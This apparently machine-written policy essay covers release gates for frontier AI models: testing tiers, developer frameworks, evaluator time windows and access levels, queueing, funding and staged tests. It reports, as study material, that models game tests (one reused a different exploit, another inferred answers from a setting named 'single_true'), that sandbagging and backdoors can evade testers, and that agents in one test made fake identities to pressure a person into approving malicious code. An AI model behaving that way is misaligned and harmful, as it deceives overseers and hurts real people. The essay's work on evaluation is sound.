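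OpenAI's framework covers new frontier models, and it can also cover the release of an existing model's weights, a major new feature, or an update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability. If a parent model was below the company's "High" capability threshold, versions that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses from it ordinarily need no extra safety measures. The weak point is that the committee can skip the deep dive when automated results stay below the warning scores, so a poor automated test can prevent the deep dive that would have exposed it. To guard against this, OpenAI runs periodic deep dives to check the automated tests. The company announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but it was still using it to classify Astra in September.

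Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, a new frontier model gets a full assessment before its first external release. Low-risk releases, for example to a few trusted testers, are exempt if the company's governance body accepts the risk. For later versions, staff look at the model's origin, size, types of input and output, and general benchmark scores, and may add light versions of the danger tests. The company orders another full assessment if, in its own judgement, the model has become materially more capable and the gain could undermine the company's earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

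Anthropic has moved away from a full report for each release. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, requires a report on the risks of all its models every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose main risks it has already analysed publicly. For an internal model, it must do so within 30 days of judging that the model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those models. These rules govern when Anthropic must publish risk analyses, which is a weaker requirement than a set amount of testing before launch.

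In the EU, a developer can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that it complies with the AI Act. The Code allows lighter treatment, one risk at a time, of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" when compared with a reference model whose risk the developer has already found acceptable. The new model qualifies if it scores no higher on light benchmarks, opens no materially different route to harm and has no known difference that would raise the risk. The developer makes this comparison itself, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office, and doesn't need independent evaluators to test a qualifying model for that risk. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy based mainly on the Code, similarly provides for lighter and full evaluations at set points during development and after release.

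The Code's approach is sensible for small updates, and judging each risk separately avoids a lot of wasted work. But a developer that hasn't looked hard for differences will know of few. The exemption also removes the outside evaluators, who would be most likely to notice that the model shouldn't have been exempted.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which measure how far outsiders can rely on an audit's findings. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation, and at the top level they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, which they call the peak of current practice, for frontier developers generally,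 and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

| Scheme | What calls for closer work | Who judges, and on what evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated scores past preset marks, or doubts about those scores | Its Safety Advisory Group, from a report on the automated tests |
| Google DeepMind | A new frontier model, or a materially stronger version of an assessed one | The company, from model characteristics, benchmarks and light danger tests |
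| Anthropic | A model significantly more capable than those already analysed | The company, from its own assessment |
| EU Code of Practice | A model that doesn't qualify as similarly safe or safer | The developer, from a comparison with a reference model |
| Brundage and colleagues | A developer closer to the state of the art | Independent auditors examine non-public information, more of it at higher levels |

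A gate should record both the tier, which sets how much testing a release gets, and the assurance level, which describes how far the results depend on trusting the developer. Evaluators could run every test in the full tier and still have only the developer's word that they tested the right model. Brundage and colleagues also want every audit finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. A gate can do the same by listing in its verdict the model version, tools and filters that the evaluators tested, and assigning the release a tier again if any of them changes.

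### Downloadable weights

If a hosted model passes the gate by mistake, its developer can still block an abusive customer, tighten a filter or take the model down. The developer can do none of this to copies of the weights that people have downloaded, so testing before the weights are released has to be good enough to rely on without later corrections.

The safeguards can also be removed. Toh and Jain review several experiments on this. In one, researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Another team needed only about a hundred training examples, and a third found that even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. These models are older, but the method needs only the weights and some further training. Downloaded models also lack any filters that run on the developer's servers.

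A hosted model that is strong enough to be dangerous can still pass the bar if its safeguards hold, but a downloadable model has to pass based on what it can do after someone removes them. In the sample bar, it would have to meet the first two clauses, on network attacks and help for novices, and couldn't rely on the safeguard tests in the third. METR's sample policy has a similar rule, under which a developer would not openly release the weights of a model that could significantly help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons capable of mass casualties.

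Evaluators in the extended tier must therefore attack the model as its future owners could, by training it to comply with harmful requests, training it further on the dangerous subject, and connecting it to the best available tools. OpenAI likewise expects to include fine-tuning in its capability tests if it will release the weights. The people running the gate should also leave a wider margin than they would for a hosted model, whose developer can retest and respond as tools and techniques improve. Because of these improvements, OpenAI treats any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. If the limit for a hosted model is step six of a ten-step attack, a limit of step four for a downloadable one would leave some room for improvements over the following years.

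Some safeguards can still work after users download a model. METR's sample policy includes removing hazardous chemical and biological information from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Users can try to train the downloaded model on that information, so evaluators should try this too.

As Toh and Jain point out, open weights let people run models privately, adapt them to neglected languages, reproduce research and audit the models themselves. A new download may also add little risk when equally capable weights are already public, but the developer should have to prove this by running the same attacks on both models, including the further training. A weak model may get through the extended tier within days, so the tier isn't a ban on open weights.

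### Many small updates

Small updates can add up to a large change without setting off a tier trigger, just as they can under a relative bar. Suppose each update has 1.3 times the effective compute of the version before, and the rule requires a full test at four times. Comparing each version with the previous one would never trigger a full test, but comparing it with the last fully tested model would trigger one at the sixth update, which has about 4.8 times (1.3⁶) that model's effective compute. Google DeepMind prevents this problem by comparing new versions with the last one that had a full assessment. OpenAI's rule on updates is looser, since a series of small, expected gains might never count as "unexpectedly significant".

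Small changes other than added compute can also build up. A developer might add a web browser in March, a longer time limit in April and a looser filter in May, none of them important alone. The gate needs a list of changes since the last full test and a limit on how many can accumulate, say three. It also needs a maximum time between full tests, because people find better ways to use a model even when it hasn't changed. METR sets this at six months. Anthropic once had a three-month interval, missed it by three days and later extended it to six months, explaining that the shorter interval led to rushed work.

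### A developer that classifies its model too low

In all three company schemes, the developer classifies its own model. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their danger thresholds, but the developers choose the thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes Anthropic's new risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic's policy guarantees an outside review only when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and important material has been removed from the report's public version. Anthropic's officials and governing bodies judge whether a report meets both conditions, although its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can ask for a review at any time.

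A developer can honestly assign the wrong tier, because staff who planned a minor update may believe that it is one. Toh and Jain compare three ways to assign tiers. Developers can do it quickly, but nobody checks them. Legislators have the authority, but they are slow and imprecise. Toh and Jain recommend the third option, an independent body that certifies the tier against published evidence.

The simplest approach for a fast gate is to let the developer propose a tier and give an outsider two working days to raise it. The developer sends a short file with its compute figures, benchmark scores and list of changes. The outsider can't lower the tier and must name the trigger that justifies raising it, so that a nervous reviewer doesn't send every release to the full tier. Evaluators who already work inside a company, such as the four groups in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*,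 would be well placed to notice when the file leaves something out.

Random deep checks can catch misclassifications that don't show up in the paperwork. An outside body might randomly pick one in five light-tier releases for full testing, after the developer has committed to its classification. If a developer misclassifies five releases in a year, the chance of picking at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. For a single release it is only 20%, which may not deter anyone. If an undetected misclassification saves three weeks, the expected gain is 0.8 × 3, or 2.4 weeks. To cancel that gain, the penalty for being caught would have to be equivalent to at least 12 weeks of delay (0.2 × 12 = 2.4), even if full testing detects every misclassification. Few gates could impose a penalty that large for what might be an honest mistake, so random checks work better alongside a review of every classification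 than as a replacement for it.

### A trigger that no longer separates models

Triggers based on fixed benchmark scores become less useful as models improve. METR's template gives reference scores from 2024 models, including 85.7% for GPT-4o on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Triggers set below that level can still identify a small developer's first serious model. But every leading model of late 2026 would exceed them, so they can't show which of those models need more testing.

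Danger thresholds can fail in the same way. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. To avoid relying on that judgement alone, Anthropic had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

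Comparison with a named model is a good temporary replacement, because evaluators can usually tell which of two models is stronger even when they can't locate a threshold. To catch the problem early, the people running the gate should record how often each trigger applies. If the result has been the same for the last ten releases, they should check whether the trigger still measures anything. If it doesn't, they should treat it as met until they have a replacement. This requires extra tests, but it gives everyone a reason to fix the trigger.

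### Three releases

In this invented example, a developer brings three releases to the gate. The first is a minor update to its hosted chatbot, the second since a full test three months ago, with a new biology filter. The second is a major hosted model that can work unattended for days. The third is a small model that people will be able to download. The gate applies its rules in order:

1. If people can download the weights, the release goes to the extended tier.
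2. Otherwise it goes to the full tier if the answer to any of the next four questions in the table is yes.
3. Everything else goes to the light tier, with safeguard tests in each domain where the safeguards have changed.

| Question | Minor update | Major hosted model | Downloadable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people download the weights? | No | No | Yes |
| Does it have at least 4 times the effective compute of the last fully tested model? | No, 1.7 times | Yes, 5 times | No, 0.2 times |
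| Does it score clearly higher on any benchmark for a dangerous domain? | No | Yes, in hacking | No |
| Can it use new kinds of tools or work unattended for longer? | No | Yes | Yes, users can add their own |
| Have there been three changes, or six months, since the last full test? | No | No | No |
| Have the safeguards changed? | Yes, in biology | Yes, in all domains | Users can remove them |
| Tier | Light, plus biology safeguards | Full | Extended |

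The developer proposes the light tier for the downloadable model because it is much smaller than any model the company hosts. The outside reviewer moves it to a higher tier based on the first question alone. The evaluators then spend four days training the model to attack the simulated network, but it never gets past step two. They also train it on laboratory problems, and novices who use it do no better than novices with web search. The downloadable model meets both capability clauses before the evaluators have finished testing the major hosted model, which reached step seven on the second day.

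## Preparing testers before the model arrives

A release's tier sets how much testing it needs, but the launch date often limits the time available. The test window is the time between an evaluator's first working access to a model and the date the evaluator's findings are due. Published windows range from three working days to about three weeks. Evaluators who start preparing when the model arrives will spend much of that time on work they could have finished months earlier.

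### How long evaluators have had

For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen used an AI model to collect dates from system cards and evaluators' reports up to April 2026, then spot-checked and corrected them. The table shows six of the entries in working days, excluding weekends.

| Model | Evaluator | Published window | Working days | Where the figure appears |
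|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days | 5 | METR's report |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days | 5 | OpenAI's system card |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks | 15 | METR's report |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AI Security Institute | 8 days | 6 | Anthropic's system card |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 | Anthropic's system card |
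| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 | OpenAI's system card |

Many developers publish no dates, so these windows may not be typical. In a survey by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind reported a longest window of three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI reported more than five weeks for Grok 4. Neither named its evaluators, so their answers are hard to check.

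METR's work on GPT-5 shows why the due date for results matters as well as the length of the testing period. METR sent OpenAI preliminary results on Friday 1 August 2025, and OpenAI released the model the following Thursday. If the results had been bad, OpenAI would have had three working days to respond before launch.

Two documents recommend more time than most evaluators get. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks and testing methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, uses the same figure, which is "often necessary" for substantially novel systems in the wording miclchen quotes. All six windows in the table are shorter. Charnock and colleagues treat 20 business days as the minimum a signatory of the Code should offer, and in January 2026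 they knew of no developer that had offered more.

The Code's 20 days include designing or adapting the tests, debugging them, running them and analysing the results. A team that has designed the tests and done most of the debugging in advance should need less time. But the Code doesn't guarantee a shorter period for prepared teams, and a signatory that gave its evaluators ten days would have to defend the choice. From 2 August 2026, the European Commission could use its powers under the AI Act to request information, demand access to models or recall them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

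### When Apollo Research declined to give an assessment

Anthropic gave Apollo Research a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and a second on Monday 26 January. Anthropic released the model on Thursday 5 February, which left at most eight working days between the second checkpoint and launch day. Apollo has indicated that it had less time than these dates suggest. It expected to need significant time to develop the necessary experiments. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo decided "to not provide any formal assessment" at that stage.

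Apollo was right to decline, because a hurried report that found nothing alarming would have looked like a pass. A gate should record such a domain as "not assessed" rather than "no problem found".

Better preparation might have helped only in part. Evaluators can write a test of network attacks a year ahead, but they may not know which other experiments to run until they have seen how the model behaves. The best remedy is to give them earlier access to a checkpoint, so that they still have time to run those experiments. The contract can also specify the shortest window the evaluator will accept for each kind of test, so that the developer knows, before announcing a launch date, that a shorter window will make the verdict incomplete.

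### What evaluators can finish beforehand

The table divides a 20-day window into its parts and estimates how much time preparation could save. The numbers are illustrative, and a laboratory study with human volunteers would take longer.

| Part of the window | Days without preparation | Days with preparation | Work done in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access for every tester to every agreed version | 2 | 0 | Contracts, security checks, accounts |
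| Set-up of the test software | 5 | 1 | Rehearsal on an early checkpoint |
| Elicitation | 4 | 3 | A library of prompts and tools that worked on earlier models |
| Test runs | 3 | 2 | Reserved computing and agreed request limits |
| Analysis | 3 | 2 | Tested scoring methods, baselines on the previous model |
| Writing | 2 | 1 | A draft report with blanks for the results |
| Developer's response | 1 | 1 | A named contact with time set aside |
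| Total | 20 | 10 | |

The time needed for elicitation shrinks least because evaluators have to learn how to get the best out of the particular model. Cutting elicitation short is also the most dangerous way to save time, since it makes the model look weaker than it is. If the testing window is shorter than planned, evaluators should drop a whole domain and report the gap rather than rush elicitation in every domain.

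Contracts take the longest to prepare, and nearly everything in them can be settled without the new model. They should specify which versions the evaluator will receive, including one without refusal training or filters, and what the evaluator may publish. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI said that evaluators need its approval to publish work done before a release, and Google DeepMind said that its own staff write the reports after receiving the evaluators' analyses. An evaluator who wants to report directly to the gate has to get that right agreed before there are any results.

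Request limits can take up a whole testing window. The survey found that Google DeepMind and xAI gave evaluators higher limits than ordinary customers but still capped them. A jailbreak search as large as FAR.AI's needs 60,000 requests in its first round, because it tries 1,500 combinations of techniques on eight requests in each of five domains. That round would take 12 days at 5,000 requests a day, or two days at 30,000.

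Evaluators also need test sets that the developer has never seen. If the answers get into a model's training data, the model will look more capable than it is. The error is more dangerous in safeguard tests, because a developer that knows the attacks can block them and leave similar ones open. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* forbids signatories to store or analyse what evaluators send and receive in test runs without the evaluators' express permission. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind and xAI reported that they keep no logs of evaluators' work, while OpenAI offers this on request, where it is technically feasible before release. An evaluator who doesn't ask before testing starts may reveal the test set to the developer.

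A rehearsal exposes faults that would otherwise surface in the first week, such as an expired password, a tool that times out after an hour, or a grader that marks a refusal as a success. The team runs every automated test on an early checkpoint, using the real accounts, and writes a draft report from the results. If the developer has no checkpoint to share, the team can use the developer's current public model. The scores don't count towards the verdict, because the released model may differ from the checkpoint.

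By running baselines on the previous model, the team learns how long each test takes and what score is typical. Testers still have to rerun the reference model in the same week as the new one for the comparison in the sample bar, but by then the team will know that the rerun works. In an uplift study, evaluators can do more in advance because the control group uses only web search. They can recruit all the volunteers, assign them to groups at random and finish with the control group before the model arrives. They shouldn't let many months pass before testing the other volunteers, though, because search tools improve too.

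### What deeper access lets a tester find

Ten well-prepared days are much less useful if the evaluator can only type questions and read answers. The taxonomy in Charnock et al. separately considers how much time evaluators get, what they can do to the model, and what the developer tells them about it, then combines the three into access levels AL1 to AL3.

| Level | What testers can do | What the developer tells them | What they can find | Time |
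|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the answers and written reasoning, with filters on or off, including from versions without refusal training | The system prompt (the model's standing instructions), dangerous topics in the training data, the safeguards in place | Obvious weaknesses and a rough idea of what the model can do | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also train the model on their own data, and see the probability of each word and how the filters respond | Also the settings used in the released product and how the company ran its own tests | Abilities that prompts alone miss, and weak points in the filters | At least 20 business days |
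| AL3 | Also inspect and alter the model's internal workings, and test the filters directly | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | Hidden behaviour, including signs that the model is holding back | More than 20 business days |

A deeper level of access can save time, for example by letting evaluators see the model's probabilities. Suppose a model chooses a dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. An evaluator who can only read answers would still have a standard error of 4.6 percentage points after asking 100 times (the square root of 0.3 × 0.7 / 100). An evaluator who can see the probabilities can read off the 30% after one request. This doesn't work for a long attack on a network, where the model could take millions of different paths, so evaluators still have to run those attempts in full.

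More access doesn't always make up for less time. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators on a short deadline may be unable to use extra information, and that deeper access usually takes longer to exploit. Information doesn't replace access either. Even someone who has read all the training data can find it very hard to detect a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves, from the model's answers alone.

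Most outside testing appears to use prompts alone. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, the deepest access that OpenAI and xAI reported was to a version without refusal training or filters, and Google DeepMind reported access with the filters off. These are all AL1 access. Testers have also had little information about the models. According to a Future of Life Institute (2026) paper on the Commission's powers of access, METR reported limited access to information about OpenAI's o3 when it tested the model, and warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning deliberate underperformance by the model.

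Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for the largest jumps or where the decision to deploy depends on the results. Taken literally, that last condition would put every model at a release gate in AL3, because the gate exists to make release depend on results. That is too much to require now, because as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried AL3's full internal access on a closed model, and the analysis would take more than 20 business days. AL2 is a better default for the full tier, and Charnock and colleagues think developers could provide it today. The light tier can use AL1-style access, although it lasts only a few days, well short of AL1's 20 days.

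### What access costs the developer

Developers have reasons to hesitate. A version without refusal training could help a dishonest evaluator carry out a cyberattack. Word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) therefore recommends giving assessors the minimum information necessary, and only once they have shown they can protect it.

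A developer can reduce many of the security risks of giving testers access. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let testers work through an interface. It can also issue accounts that expire on a set date, log what each tester does and show the most sensitive documents only in a supervised room. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries already use such measures for inspections. These measures take staff time, however, and the engineers who could set them up are probably also preparing the launch. With a standing liaison and a standard contract, the company would not have to arrange everything again for each model.

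If the developer alone decides what is "minimum necessary", it can use that standard to justify withholding whatever would have revealed a problem. The evaluator should list what each test needs, and the two sides should settle disagreements before the model arrives, when neither has a result to protect.

The objection to deep access is much weaker for a downloadable model. The developer plans to publish the weights within weeks, so showing them to evaluators wouldn't give away a lasting secret. The developer must still prevent a leak before the release decision.

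### Why a busy team is a slow one

Even a prepared evaluator with good access can't start on time if it is still testing another model. Suppose one team tests 20 models a year and spends ten working days on each. It is busy for 200 days of a 250-day year, or 80% of the time. If models arrive at random, the average one still waits 20 working days before testing begins.

The wait is long because models arrive in bunches. When a new model arrives, there is an 80% chance that the team is busy, with on average half of a ten-day test remaining, so the average wait for the current test to finish is 0.8 × 5 = 4 days. The new model also has to wait for any models already in the queue. Models arrive at a rate of 20 / 250 = 0.08 a day, so if the average total wait is W days, the queue contains 0.08 × W models on average, which need 0.8 × W days of testing. The total wait is therefore W = 4 + 0.8W, which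 gives W = 20 days.

The general formula for tests of a fixed length is:

average wait = (share of time busy × test length) / (2 × share of time idle)

Halving the length of each test to five days leaves the team busy only 40% of the time and cuts the average wait by more than 90%, to (0.4 × 5) / (2 × 0.6), or about 1.7 days.

| Arrangement for 20 models a year | Share of time busy | Average wait in working days | Average wait plus test |
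|---|---|---|---|
| One team, 10 days each | 80% | 20 | 30 |
| One team, 5 days each | 40% | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| Two teams with half the models each, 10 days each | 40% | 3.3 | 13.3 |
| One team, 16 tests of 5 days and 4 of 30 days | 80% | 40 | 50 |

The last row has the same total workload as the first, but the wait is twice as long because a model that arrives during a 30-day test may have to wait weeks for it to finish. This matters for a tiered gate, which mixes short and long tests on purpose. If a second team took all 16 short tests, those tests would wait about 1.2 days on average. Without a second team, the evaluators could agree to interrupt a long test whenever a light-tier release comes in.

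A team that spent the full 20 business days on each model couldn't test 20 models a year, because that would take 400 working days. It could complete at most 12, and only if the next model were always ready when a test ended, so the queue would keep growing.

Competitors often launch close together, which makes the queue worse than it would be if releases arrived at random. For example, METR received GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025, and the AI Security Institute began testing Claude Opus 4.5 nine days later. Advance booking can shorten the queue by spacing out arrivals. If the 20 models came exactly 12.5 working days apart, none would wait, even with the team busy 80% of the time. Developers should therefore give evaluators a provisional date as soon as they have one. Evaluators would still need some spare capacity, because training runs slip and companies bring launches forward to answer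 rivals, but booking can reduce how much.

A team that has no model to test 60% of the time would use the gaps to write new test sets, rehearse and run baselines. The preparation described above has to happen at some point, and people can put it down when a model arrives. It would be a mistake to fill the gaps with commitments to other customers that the team can't break.

### Paying for spare capacity

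Evaluators have little spare capacity, as the American center CAISI (now called CAISSI) shows. The think tank IFP put the center's funding for fiscal year 2026 at about $15 million, made up of a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* counts 20 to 30 full-time staff. They are responsible for far more than pre-release testing, including technical standards and studies of Chinese models.

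A second testing team of ten technical employees would cost about $4.5 million a year, based on IFP's cost estimates. Each employee costs about $350,000 a year in total, or $3.5 million for ten. IFP adds 10% for overheads, then 18% of the new total for contractors, grants and computing. The result is nearly a third of the center's budget but small compared with the sums its supporters want. It may be too low for a team that runs agents for days at a time, since computing is one of the largest costs of such tests.

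The proposals differ widely in size:

- IFP estimates that a limited center would need $26 million a year, and one able to carry out all its tasks would need $84 million. The president's budget request for 2027 asked for $27 million, partly for rapid testing of frontier systems.
- The America First Policy Institute asks for $50 million to $100 million a year.
- Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, calls for at least $100 million. Sexton cites the America First Policy Institute in support, although $100 million is the top of that institute's range.
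- Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged center with an annual budget of $67 million to $155 million, plus $155 million to $275 million to set it up.

Congress has moved slowly. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill to write the center into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Authorisation only permits spending, so lawmakers would still have to provide the money separately.

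A bigger budget wouldn't automatically make the gate faster. IFP's estimate for the fully equipped center includes $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million for running evaluations and monitoring the field. That split fits the case for preparation. But IFP also expects that tests, once built, can run for many years before they need major updates, which looks optimistic now that OpenAI's models have beaten the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. If a center planned to move its test builders to other work after the first few years, it could be left without useful tests for its remaining staff to run. A release gate's budget should reserve a team's time for incoming models and keep funding people to replace tests that are no longer hard enough.

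New funding also takes time to add testing capacity, because qualified people are hard to hire. The America First Policy Institute reports that federal pay for most technical staff is capped at $195,200, while the median software engineer at a leading AI company earns more than $500,000. The Frontier Model Forum says that few people have both skill in elicitation and deep knowledge of a dangerous field. A second team funded this year may not be working until next year, several model generations later.

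Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic support for evaluators outside government as unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund. Some evaluators already receive help from the companies they test. METR acknowledges that developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have given it access to models and tokens, the units in which companies meter model use. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* requires an independent evaluator to have no financial dependence on the developer. A common fund would fit that rule better than fees from a single company, as long as the companies can't cut off an evaluator whose findings they dislike.

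The shortage of evaluators can exempt a developer from outside testing. Under the Code, a signatory may proceed without independent evaluators if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint anyone qualified. It must then account for the added uncertainty in its risk assessment. If every qualified team is booked for months, a developer can search in good faith, meet this condition, and release its model without an outside test.

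## Running the tests in stages

Once the model arrives, a prepared team starts with the cheapest tests, which are question sets, short agent tasks and standard attacks on the safeguards. The team then runs targeted tests in the areas this first screen flagged, and human experts investigate whatever is still unresolved. Laboratory trials with volunteers take too long to fit into a launch schedule, so evaluators have to run them on earlier models.

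| Stage | Typical duration | Staff for one domain | Rough cost | What a good result can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | A few days | 2 testers for 2 days | $6,000 plus computing | Danger from a model far below the bar, and well-known holes in the safeguards |
| Targeted tests | 1 to 2 weeks | 3 testers for 7 days | $29,000 plus computing | That a better prompt, tool or time limit would carry the model over the bar |
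| Expert work | Several weeks | 4 specialists for 10 days | $56,000 plus computing | That a faulty test produced the result, or that a specialist could beat the safeguards in the same time |
| Slow studies | Several weeks to months | 4 staff for 60 days, 100 paid volunteers | $456,000 plus a laboratory | Large practical help to novices |

The durations draw on estimates by the AI Security Institute, whose early pilot used a similar sequence. The staffing is illustrative. The costs are based on $1,400 per working day, from IFP's figure of $350,000 a year for a technical employee, and $30 an hour for 40 hours per volunteer. The institute allowed one to two weeks even for automated tests, including checking and reporting, so a screen takes a few days only if the team has prepared.

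### The automated screen

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a typical biology screen. The company gave the model four sets of questions and compared its scores with thresholds taken from human experts' results.

| Question set | Threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
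| Fixing errors in published protocols (108) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Know-how that people rarely write down (60) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished protocols (156) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. Scored this way, Astra beat the thresholds on three of the four sets, and OpenAI treated it as "High" capability in biology. Models now score so well on two of those three sets that OpenAI is considering retiring them, and a screen saves no time if it flags every new model.

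The same card describes a screen for a higher capability level. To check whether Astra could help experts create new biological threats, OpenAI used four prediction tasks based largely on unpublished laboratory data. In one, the model predicted how well altered virus shells would package their contents. It scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, almost the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also missed the threshold on the other three tasks, so OpenAI did not treat the model as having reached the higher level.

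Standard attacks on safeguards are just as quick to run. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan runs its own benchmarks on each new release and keeps the questions private so they stay out of training data.

In cybersecurity, a quick screen can no longer clear a leading model. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the newest models have also begun to exceed the limits of the AI Security Institute's cyber tests. For such a model, the screen mainly helps the team decide where to start the harder tests.

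Question sets should run before agent tasks because they are much cheaper. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), researchers have cut the computing for question sets by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked models in nearly the same order. For agent tasks, the best reduction is by a factor of 2 to 3.5. One large project paid about $40,000 for 21,730 agent attempts, or less than $2 each, but a single pass through GAIA, a test of general assistants, can cost $2,829.

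### Targeted tests

The biggest difference between the screen and the targeted tests is how long the model may work. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks only when they could use 10 million tokens or more. No model finished the institute's simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. When the institute raised the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the best models went from reliably completing cyber tasks that take a human about 2 hours to completing ones that take 14.

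A low token limit cuts off the longest and most worrying tasks first. It also hides progress, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. But on a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within the usual limit, so evaluators can keep the highest limits for work such as hacking, where a model can check its own progress. The institute tests at several limits and checks whether the results are still rising.

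The AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in stages. It gave the model about five tries at each task, with up to 50 million tokens per try, and the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a 32-step network attack, because even expert-level tasks test single skills and a real intruder has to chain many together.

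Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, evaluated GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI. Its hardest tests use real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the seven in the top category. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on longer attack tasks rose from 27% to 59%. These results leave little doubt that the new model is more dangerous. They also show where it still fails, which can't be learned from a perfect score on an easy benchmark.

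Model use is affordable at this stage. *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, a second-hand summary of tests by the institute and Irregular, reports that a run of 50 million tokens costs about $10 on average and $60 at most. At those prices, 78 tasks with five tries each would cost between $3,900 and $23,400. Prices vary between models, so a team should measure its own costs during the rehearsal.

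Long agent tests also need live monitoring. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute ran a cyber challenge 122 times using several models, with open internet access and the developers' cyber filters off. In 10 of those runs, according to the institute's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people and organisations. One agent created fake identities to press a volunteer into approving malicious code. Security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving the system and stopped all the runs within an hour, but nobody had been watching the test itself. The institute is now adding live monitoring, and its testers must justify any internet access. Evaluators on a deadline have another reason to do the same, because an incident like this can use up their remaining testing time.

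### Expert work

Specialists can set tasks that have no answer key. OpenAI's security experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel through previously unknown flaws. They supervised it for safety and checked its results, but could not give it ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack. Astra broke into the kernel within 12 hours.

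Specialists also read transcripts, the full records of what a model did, to check whether a score reflects the ability being tested. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one from 2024, and used that instead. OpenAI warns that Astra's perfect score may be inflated for this reason. In a protein test, some versions of the model inferred the number of right answers from a software setting that included the words "single_true".

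Experts cannot read every transcript before a release deadline. After its July incident, the AI Security Institute combined automated scanning of all the transcripts with expert analysis. A release gate can use the same combination, as long as the experts also read a random sample of transcripts, because a scanner can only flag what somebody thought to look for.

The choice of red-teamers affects the result. In Gray Swan's 12-day public competition in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break the safeguards of 26 models. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded. A team of three or four red-teamers with no record of breaking models could easily report that the safeguards held.

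### Slow studies

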